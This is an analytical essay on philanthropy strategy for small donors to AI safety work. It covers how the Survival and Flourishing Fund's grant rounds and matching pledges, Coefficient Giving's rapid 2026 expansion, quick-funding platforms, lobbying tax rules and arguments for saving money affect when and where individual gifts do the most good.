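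The list also goes out of date. If many readers give to the top few groups, those shortfalls close but the published figures stay the same. A small donor can use the list to choose three or four groups, then ask each one what it has raised since the round and what it would do with more. That takes an hour or two, far less than finding and judging the groups from scratch.

The reader who sold an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares after Todd's post could have covered 4 percent of the first $5 million. That donor couldn't freely choose when to sell, because OpenAI wasn't publicly traded and the sale went through an offer to buy shares from existing holders, which the company made only every year or two. Someone in that position may have to decide how much to give before knowing what a grant round will leave unfunded.

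### Before the round or after it

A gift made just before a round can lead SFF to grant less, but a gift made just after it goes toward a shortfall that SFF has already decided not to fill.

In the earlier example, the two applicants each received $200,000 from a $400,000 budget. If a donor gives A $30,000 before the round and the recommender takes it into account, A starts further down its curve, so the software gives A $180,000 and B $220,000. A ends up only $10,000 better off, which makes the offset share two thirds. If the $30,000 had gone to B instead, the offset share would have been one third, because B's curve is flatter and the software would have moved less money away from B.

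By the recommender's curves, the money A loses does about as much good at B, where the next dollar is also worth about 6. A small gift therefore does about 6 units of good per dollar whether it comes before or after the round. A donor who agrees with SFF's evaluators has no reason to wait, and giving before the round lets A start work sooner.

A donor who disagrees does have a reason. Suppose the donor thinks A's next dollar is worth 9, and agrees that B's is worth 6. A gift before the round does

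⅓ × 9 + ⅔ × 6 = 7

units of good per dollar, and one afterwards does 9. With ninety similar applicants instead of two, the software would spread nearly all of the early gift over the other eighty-nine, and it would do only about 6.

Real recommenders are unlikely to be so responsive. They have to skim every eligible application but not study each one, so they would probably miss a $1,000 gift, though they would notice a $100,000 gift that the applicant lists in its budget. This reason to wait is therefore stronger for larger gifts and weak for most small donors.

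Waiting until after a round also gives donors more information, and this benefit doesn't depend on size. Nobody knows beforehand which applicants the round will leave short or how far SFF will exceed its estimate. Afterwards the grants are public, and the shortfall list may be too. SFF's recent rounds have finished in the second half of the year, so people who give in December already have most of this information without deliberately waiting for it.

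Even a gift made after the round may be offset the next year if the group still has money left when it applies again.

### Matching pledges

SFF's matching pledges began in 2025. Tallinn called them an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, and applicants can decline them.

An applicant that wants a matching grant chooses the matching rate, a target for outside donations, a deadline, and an amount it would like as an ordinary grant first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an institute that asks for $35,000 as an ordinary grant and hopes to raise $50,000 from outside donors with a 2-to-1 match, which limits the match to $100,000. If the round's total recommendation is $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a matching pledge for the other $65,000. If the total is $20,000, there is no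 match.

Applicants who accept a match get a boost in the simulation. The software estimates how much good SFF's money would do with the outside donations and without them, then multiplies the applicant's curves by the ratio of the first estimate to the second.

In the two-applicant example, A's $200,000 is worth 16 units on the table's scale (value per dollar times hundreds of thousands of dollars). If it attracts another $200,000 from outside donors, the combined $400,000 is worth 24 units, so the software multiplies A's curve by 1.5. Rerunning the $400,000 round then gives A $275,000 and B $125,000, which moves $75,000 from B to A before the outside donors have given anything. If they would have given to A without a match, B loses that money even though the match brought in no extra donations.

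SFF matches only donations that reach the group after the pledge is announced and before the deadline. A gift that arrives a week before the announcement attracts no matching money from Tallinn and may also reduce the grant. A donor's earlier promise still counts if the money arrives within the window.

The 2025 rates varied a lot. If we extend the earlier match formula to a rate of ρ, each dollar given does (1 + ρ)g − ρh units of good, where g is the value of a dollar to the group and h is its value in Tallinn's next best use. The table sets g at 10 throughout for illustration.

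| Matching rate | A group that chose it | Released by $1,000 | Good per dollar if h is 8 | Good per dollar if h is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Centre for the Governance of AI | $250 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | METR | $1,000 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | Flourishing Future Foundation | $3,000 | 16 | 4 |

As with Open Philanthropy's 2023 match, a higher rate helps only if the group is the better use of the funder's money. Tallinn must also be someone who would otherwise have kept that money back. *A simple idea for making donation matching counterfactual* describes the common doubt that a matching funder would usually have given anyway, and proposes a contract that destroys the funder's money if nobody matches it. SFF's pledges aren't legally binding, and the unclaimed money presumably stays with Tallinn.

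The condition may have mattered in 2025. The 29 pledges came to $8.83 million, excluding $0.88 million that SFF had first awarded as speculation grants. At the chosen rates, releasing all $8.83 million would have taken about $15.4 million from outside donors. The Centre for the Governance of AI needed almost $2.8 million to claim its $696,000, while the Flourishing Future Foundation needed only $90,000 to claim $270,000. An extra gift is more likely to release money at a group that will struggle to reach its target than at one that will reach it easily.

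SFF also pays out only when a group has earned at least $10,000 in matching money in a quarter, which is another obstacle for very small gifts. At a matching rate of 0.25, the group would have to raise $40,000 in three months.

### The cost to grantees of waiting

If every donor waits until the pledges are public, applicants are short of money in the meantime. Groups had to apply to the 2026 main round by 22 April, and SFF expected to pay by the end of the year, up to eight months later. A group that missed the deadline could wait about twenty months for money if the next round keeps the same timetable. In *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, SFF reported receiving many emails from organisations that wanted money faster.

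How much delay a match is worth depends on how quickly the gift loses value. Suppose waiting leaves a dollar worth a fraction w of what it would do for the group now. With g at 10, h at 8 and a one-to-one match, waiting is better only if

20w − 8 > 10

so w must be above 0.9. If the delay costs the group more than a tenth of the gift's value, the donor should give at once and forgo the match. Caleb Parikh's guess for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, that three months' delay cost 29 percent, would settle the matter easily. A group with a year's money in the bank might lose almost nothing.

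Before the round, the donor also doesn't know whether the group will get a pledge. If the chance of a pledge is one half, and a late gift without one is worth only 10w, waiting is better only when w is above about 0.93.

A speculation grant can keep a group running until the round ends, but the amounts are often small. In 2025, SFF recommended $85,000 for FABRIC, which had received only $10,000 of it in advance. The other $75,000 was a matching pledge that FABRIC could claim only by raising money elsewhere. A donor can ask an applicant how many months of salaries it can cover, and give before the round if that is shorter than the wait.

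## Spending of a billion dollars a year and what it leaves to individuals, 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds recommended about $145 million from 2019 to 2025. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. A donor who had relied on Coefficient Giving's expectations from March would have been badly wrong about how much other money was coming.

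### From March to September

The March warning that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 was due to limited staff time. Helping to create new groups takes far more work per dollar at first than giving more to existing ones. Coefficient Giving let each team decide how to balance increasing its giving now against preparing for later growth, but preferred later growth if the two conflicted.

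By May, it expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026, and by September it was on track to commit more than that.

This is partly because its leaders came to expect transformative AI sooner. They cited AI companies' revenue growth and AI systems that write software on their own, though they thought most of their grants were worth making even if transformative AI takes longer.

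The expected wave of new donors is a reason to spend early, even for a funder that doesn't think AI is close. Reid argues that in global health, if other funders will soon pay for the cheapest ways to save lives, Good Ventures can do more good by spending its money before they arrive. In the earlier notation, new money lowers v(t) in later years, so the funder should spend more now. Coefficient Giving can do this only as fast as its staff can make grants.

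Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also makes much larger grants. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026.

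### How far to trust an announced rate

A few very large grants can greatly change a monthly total. If Coefficient Giving commits exactly $1 billion in 2026, August accounts for 35 percent of it, and the other eleven months average $59 million. Multiplying August's total by twelve would instead give $4.2 billion a year.

Money committed in one year may also be paid out over several. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. If Coefficient Giving counts all of that in 2026, the total overstates how much work the money will fund this year, and the 2027 total could look low even if grantees are spending more than ever.

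The figure for AI safety is a projection for one year. Donors to global health have firmer numbers, because Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving have promised $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028.

Forecasts of what new donors will give are much less precise. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives a figure of $100 billion a year. Anthropic went public in November, but employees usually can't sell their shares for some months after a listing. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but the pledges aren't legally binding. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without giving a deadline.

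This spending could also shrink. In October, Chen asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter reported getting an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Suppose a small donor's gift would do 10 percent less good in two years than today if there is no crash. With a 10 percent chance of a crash, waiting is better only if the gift would do more than 1.9 times as much good after a crash as it would today. That is doubtful if the crash also makes AI safety less urgent.

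A small donor needs only a rough estimate of the total. Suppose other funders give AI safety $800 million a year and Coefficient Giving gives either $500 million or $1.5 billion. In Shulman's simple model, where each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good, an extra dollar does about 1.8 times as much good in the low case as in the high one. That matters, but Coefficient Giving estimated that the best grants it could offer outside donors were 2 to 5 times as good as its own marginal grants. Most people would gain more from finding a project that large funders can't or won't support than from forecasting Coefficient Giving's budget.

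### Why good projects still lack money

The main funders gave or plan to give roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though these estimates include some double counting. If funding opportunities had stayed the same, this increase would cut the value of another dollar by 69 percent under Shulman's model.

The opportunities left to individual donors probably didn't stay the same. As Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size over 2025, its grants more than tripled, and one of its grantmakers thought the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. This suggests that many strong proposals had been waiting for someone to read them. The grantmaker's judgment is weaker evidence about marginal grants, because it covers all the grants together and the grantmaker was trying to recruit more grantmakers.

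The shortage of grantmakers was severe. Late in 2025, the same person estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. If nobody had joined them, each would have had to direct $30–60 million in 2026. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for one round of AI grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. It often hires fewer people than planned, and the money the additional hires would have granted then usually goes unspent for another year.

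One critic found this hard to believe. They could name five organisations that might each use another $10 million well, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits evaluators for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. They argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

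A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that much of the new staff's time would go into working out what a field lacks and finding founders, which takes longer than answering applications. They also listed reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving likes might still be short of money. A small gift does something different in each case:

| Why the group is short of money | What a small gift probably does |
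|---|---|
| It wants less of its income to come from Coefficient Giving | Adds to its budget, and may let it accept more from Coefficient Giving |
| Its next project is useful but below the funding bar | Adds to its budget, for work that Coefficient Giving rates below its other options |
| Its needs have grown since its last grant | Adds to its budget until the next renewal, when Coefficient Giving may offset it |
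| It is waiting in the queue for a renewal | Brings the work forward, then partly replaces the later grant |

Sometimes a group has no shortage because Coefficient Giving has just approved a large grant and the news hasn't spread. A donor can tell most of these cases apart with one email asking when the group last applied, what happened, and when it will apply again.

Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important work. A rejection in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against a project than it would be from a funder with plenty of staff. It is still some evidence, because the grantmakers sometimes know something unflattering about an applicant that they can't publish.

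### The smallest grant worth a grantmaker's time

A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could expect to direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At 1,800 working hours a year, $30 million is about $17,000 an hour.

This puts a rough lower limit on the grants such a person should look at. In the earlier example, the funder's last dollar was worth 8 units of good, an ordinary large grant did 9 per dollar, and an excellent small one did 12. The large grant gains 1 unit per dollar over saving the money and the small one gains 4. If a grant takes H hours and the grantmaker moves S dollars an hour, the small grant is worth investigating when its size is at least

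H × S × ¼

| Hours needed | Smallest worthwhile grant at $30 million a year | At $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $167,000 | $556,000 |
| 10 | $42,000 | $139,000 |
| 4 | $17,000 | $56,000 |

Faster approvals let a grantmaker fund smaller projects. Larger budgets per grantmaker have the opposite effect, because an hour spent on a $20,000 grant could then move more money elsewhere. If Coefficient Giving halves the time each grant takes and doubles the money each grantmaker moves, the smallest grant worth a grantmaker's time stays the same size. The 12-day decision on Tsimerman's institute was for $10 million, so it is weak evidence of how long someone who needs $15,000 will wait.

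The limit applies to grants that a large funder investigates itself. The funder can avoid it by giving $5 million to a fund with a simpler process and letting that fund make small grants. A small donor who knows an applicant personally doesn't face the limit, because they already know most of what an investigation would find.

### Projects that barely exist yet

In 2019, the organisation now called Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to students who wanted to run a summer programme on AI safety. The programme became MATS, which began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

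This example was chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, and the early money came from a large funder. But it shows how little money some important organisations once needed. A group of friends could have paid for a good part of that first year.

Early gifts become more valuable, relative to other gifts, when a lot of money is about to arrive. Take a $20,000 gift that gives a new project a 2 percent chance of growing into an organisation that can use $5 million at 9 units of good per dollar. If large funders' next-best use of money is worth 8, the expected gain is

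0.02 × $5 million × (9 − 8) = 100,000 units

An ordinary gift of $20,000 does 160,000 units of good if each dollar does 8. Suppose many new donors enter the field and the next-best use of money drops to 5 units per dollar. The ordinary gift then does only 100,000 units, but helping to create the new organisation does 400,000, because the large funders' $5 million would do much more good there than in its next-best use. These numbers are invented, and a 2 percent chance might be far too high for a stranger's plan.

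In September, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. It is especially interested in founders who now work at the leading AI companies. Small donors have little to add once such a founder is talking to Coefficient Giving. They can still help someone who isn't ready to apply, for instance by covering two months' rent while a researcher writes a proposal or tests whether anyone wants what they plan to build.

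Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals so its staff could spend more time creating organisations. Some people with small projects therefore lost a place to apply in the same year total funding roughly tripled.

### When quick funds can pay instead

Small donors have long had an advantage in speed. Lightcone Commons, the platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, reduces that advantage. It plans to run a funding round every three months and aims to announce grants two months after each deadline. An applicant who just misses a deadline would wait about five months for a decision, compared with perhaps twenty under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly timetable. Funders can also give individual grantors a budget to spend immediately, and Habryka hopes the platform will eventually get some money to most successful applicants within a week or two.

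The table takes Parikh's guess from 2023, that a three-month delay cost the Long-Term Future Fund 29 percent of a gift's value, and applies the same rate to other delays:

| How long the project would otherwise wait | Value lost by waiting |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5 percent |
| 3 months | 29 percent |
| 5 months | 43 percent |
| 8 months | 60 percent |
| 20 months | 90 percent |

The table shows roughly how much a small donor gains by paying first for work that a quick fund would have paid for anyway. The gain is large compared with waiting for a yearly round, but almost nothing compared with waiting for a fund that answers in two weeks. The longer delays are little more than illustrations, since Parikh's guess was about one fund in an unusually bad year.

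The platform also weakens the incentive to give last. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, if funders with budgets of $1 million and $100,000 both want a project to receive $110,000, the first pays $100,000 and the second pays $10,000. If both join the round and report their preferences honestly, neither can save money by hiding its interest until the other has paid, as Alice and Bob could in GiveWell's example.

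Most individuals don't give enough to join Lightcone Commons. According to Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the first round would distribute about $20 million and was open to anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year. Someone who gives $5,000 to an applicant just before a round may just reduce what the round's funders give that applicant. The gift is more useful to a project that needs money before the next announcement, or that the evaluators have already passed over.

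Other sources of quick funding have appeared or grown. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026, and Manifund can often pay within days. These funds are tiny beside Coefficient Giving, but a few million dollars is enough for hundreds of $10,000 emergency grants.

Public advice for ordinary donors was thinner than usual this giving season. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, had no time to update a long annual guide to nonprofits and instead recommended a few top options, focusing on Lightcone Commons, where Mowshowitz had been an evaluator in the first round. The same post included an appeal for $650,000 from Balsa Research, a policy group that Mowshowitz helps to run. The group thought this would let it grow about as fast as was realistic over the next year. Its one full-time analyst works on shipping policy,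 not AI, but the appeal gives a figure beyond which more money would stop helping, and donors should look for one in any appeal.

### Lobbying and elections

Under US tax law, most of the organisations that matter here are either 501(c)(3)s or 501(c)(4)s. A 501(c)(3) is a charity that can do only a limited amount of lobbying and can't support or oppose candidates, but donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation that can lobby without limit and do some campaign work, as long as campaigning isn't its main activity, but gifts to it aren't deductible.

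Some donors argue that individuals should move their money from research charities to 501(c)(4)s. Their case is roughly this:

1. Research charities now receive tens of millions of dollars each from large funders. MATS, for example, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025.
2. Most private foundations and donor-advised funds can give little or nothing to 501(c)(4)s, and other large funders avoid them to protect their reputations.
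3. AI companies will adopt costly safety measures reliably only if the law requires it.
4. The other side spends far more. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first nine months of 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in the whole year.

Individuals who give to a 501(c)(4) give up the tax deduction they would get for giving to a charity. From 2026, US donors can't deduct the first part of their giving, up to 0.5 percent of their income, and the deduction is worth at most 35 percent of the rest. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can't deduct the first $25,000, and saves $341,250 in tax on the rest. The gift costs the donor $658,750, so a dollar to a 501(c)(4) has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar to the charity to be the better choice.

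The hurdle is lower for most people. Someone who earns $100,000, pays tax at 22 percent and itemises their deductions saves $990 by giving $5,000 to a charity. For them, the 501(c)(4) has to do about 1.25 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. People who don't itemise get at most a small deduction, so giving to either costs them nearly the same. The calculation is different for donors who give shares, because giving them to a charity also avoids capital gains tax.

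The comparison with industry lobbying is the weakest part of the argument. Not all of that $92 million went to opposing safety rules, and a gap in total spending is weak evidence of what another $1,000 would do. If the industry already outspends safety groups by a hundred to one, an individual's gift might change the outcome on a neglected issue or might have no effect. An early version of the argument also relied on a count of only three policy grants in Coefficient Giving's public list for 2025, until a reader pointed out several others worth more than $1 million each.

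Another objection is that a group's legal form is a poor guide to whether it needs money. Some 501(c)(3) charities, such as Palisade Research, do advocacy that large funders tend to avoid, and they need donations too. One bipartisan 501(c)(4), by contrast, started with $20 million from Anthropic. A donor who wants to support neglected advocacy has to check each group's finances, as they would for a research charity.

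It is also hard to judge how good a lobbying group is. Research groups publish papers that other people can criticise, but a lobbyist's best work may be a private conversation, so a small donor without contacts in Washington will struggle to tell effective lobbying from confident fundraising. Some groups also don't accept small gifts. ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction and has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in several countries, was taking only donations of at least $100,000.

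Gifts to candidates suit individuals better, because the legal limit of about $7,000 per donor for each candidate applies to billionaires too. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give, and their names become public. One adviser to political donors has estimated that gifts to candidates and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, though others haven't verified the estimate.

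The timing of political gifts depends on the election calendar, not on how fast large funders spend. The midterm elections were over by December 2026, so someone who wants to support candidates should probably save the money until the 2028 races take shape. A group lobbying on a bill in Congress, however, can use money immediately.

### Money from people with no stake

METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation, because it tests OpenAI's models and needs the public to trust its results. As more of the field's money comes from people who got rich from AI companies, more groups will have to decide which gifts they can accept. A watchdog that criticises Anthropic may not want to depend on donations from Anthropic's employees, however sincere they are. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI, so the older funders may not be entirely free of the problem either.

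Individuals can offer money without that connection, though only on a modest scale. Longview's fund open to the general public raised $1.5 million in 2025. That could pay for a small watchdog for a year, but not for an organisation the size of METR.

Coefficient Giving's growth makes independent money more useful in another way. Suppose a group raises $2 million from other donors and won't let any one funder supply more than half its income. In 2024, Good Ventures was willing to give it $1.5 million, which was below the limit, so another $1,000 from a small donor added at most $1,000. In 2026, Good Ventures is willing to give $5 million, but the group can accept only $2 million. Another $1,000 from a small donor now adds $2,000, because it lets the group accept $1,000 more from Good Ventures.

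By the earlier formula, 2g − h, such a gift does 12 units of good per dollar if the group's work is worth 10 and Good Ventures' alternative is worth 8. If new money lowers the alternative's value to 5, the gift does 15. This is one of the few cases in which a large funder's acceleration raises the value of a small gift. The gain depends on the group keeping to its limit, and some groups will drop theirs when the offer gets big enough.

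### If large donors wait

Some people disagree that large funders should spend faster. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson expect an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. In their conversation for Forethought, they argued that donors who take this seriously could earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing now. They also expect AI systems to do the work of skilled staff by then, so organisations could grow without waiting to hire people.

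According to Manifund, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give about 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the share should be 30 to 50 percent. For a donor with a $10 billion budget, that would mean giving $900 million to $1.5 billion a year instead of about $150 million.

Good Ventures is not following the slower plan. Its commitments to GiveWell for 2026 to 2028 and its planned AI grants for 2026 total about $5.5 billion, which would be 5 percent of a $110 billion fortune. But the new donors from AI companies haven't decided how fast to give, and their decision could affect individual donors more than anything Good Ventures does next.

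If the new donors wait, good projects will go unfunded for the next few years, and a small donor will find better uses for money now. When the new donors spend their savings, there will be far more money than before, and a small donor who also waited will be competing with them for projects. So the more large donors follow MacAskill's advice, the less reason a small donor has to copy them. If the new donors spend quickly, the projects left for small donors this year will be weaker, and it will matter less which year they give.

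In its main argument, Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding that year, and that annual funding in the field grows from $2 billion to $100 billion as new donors arrive. If everyone's investments also grow tenfold, the total becomes $1 trillion a year.

| | Gift | Field's yearly total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give now | $10,000 | $2 billion | 1 in 200,000 |
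| Wait, with savings in AI companies | $100,000 | $1 trillion | 1 in 10 million |
| Wait, with savings that grow by half | $15,000 | $1 trillion | about 1 in 67 million |

Waiting cuts a donor's share of total funding fiftyfold, even if they own the same stock as everyone else. Their investment returns cancel out, so the drop comes entirely from new donors arriving. The share of a donor with an ordinary portfolio falls much further.

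The assumption is strong. If AI labour lets donors solve problems that no amount of money could solve today, a smaller share of a much larger effort could still do more good. On these numbers, though, the opportunities would have to become 50 times better to break even. Much of the new money may also go to causes other than AI safety.

MacAskill doesn't want large donors to stop giving until then. Manifund reports that he thinks there are currently good opportunities for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year in giving. That estimate suggests one reason the case for waiting would be weaker for small donors. A billionaire who tried to spend everything at once would soon run out of the best projects to fund, but those projects could easily absorb $10,000.

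However, Coefficient Giving alone already commits more than that each year. If MacAskill's estimate is right and its grantmakers choose well, most of the best opportunities are already funded, apart from those they can't fund or haven't seen. A small donor who gives to a well-known research group because of this argument could be giving to one that already has enough money.

The dispute also affects how much a donor should worry about being offset. Suppose a dollar given to a group would do 1 unit of good there, but the large funder responds by giving the group 50 cents less and saving it. If MacAskill is right and a saved dollar does 3 units of good, the gift does 2 units in total. If a saved dollar does only 0.2 units, perhaps because it is spent too late, the gift does 0.6. A donor who agrees with Manifund should try hard to find projects that large funders won't pay for. One who agrees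 with MacAskill can worry less about being offset, but should give now only if they can find something better than investing the money.

Both sides see value in giving that makes later money more useful. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) also covers why rich donors might delegate much of their giving to other people, who would need practice and a record of good judgment before anyone trusted them with billions. Manifund argues that donors, too, learn to give well by giving and then checking what worked. MacAskill worries that his own argument might fail because scaling up philanthropy may require slow, real-world learning that AI labour can't speed up. If so, a $20,000 experiment in 2026 could, if someone records the results, teach large donors something they couldn't learn quickly in 2029 however much they spent.
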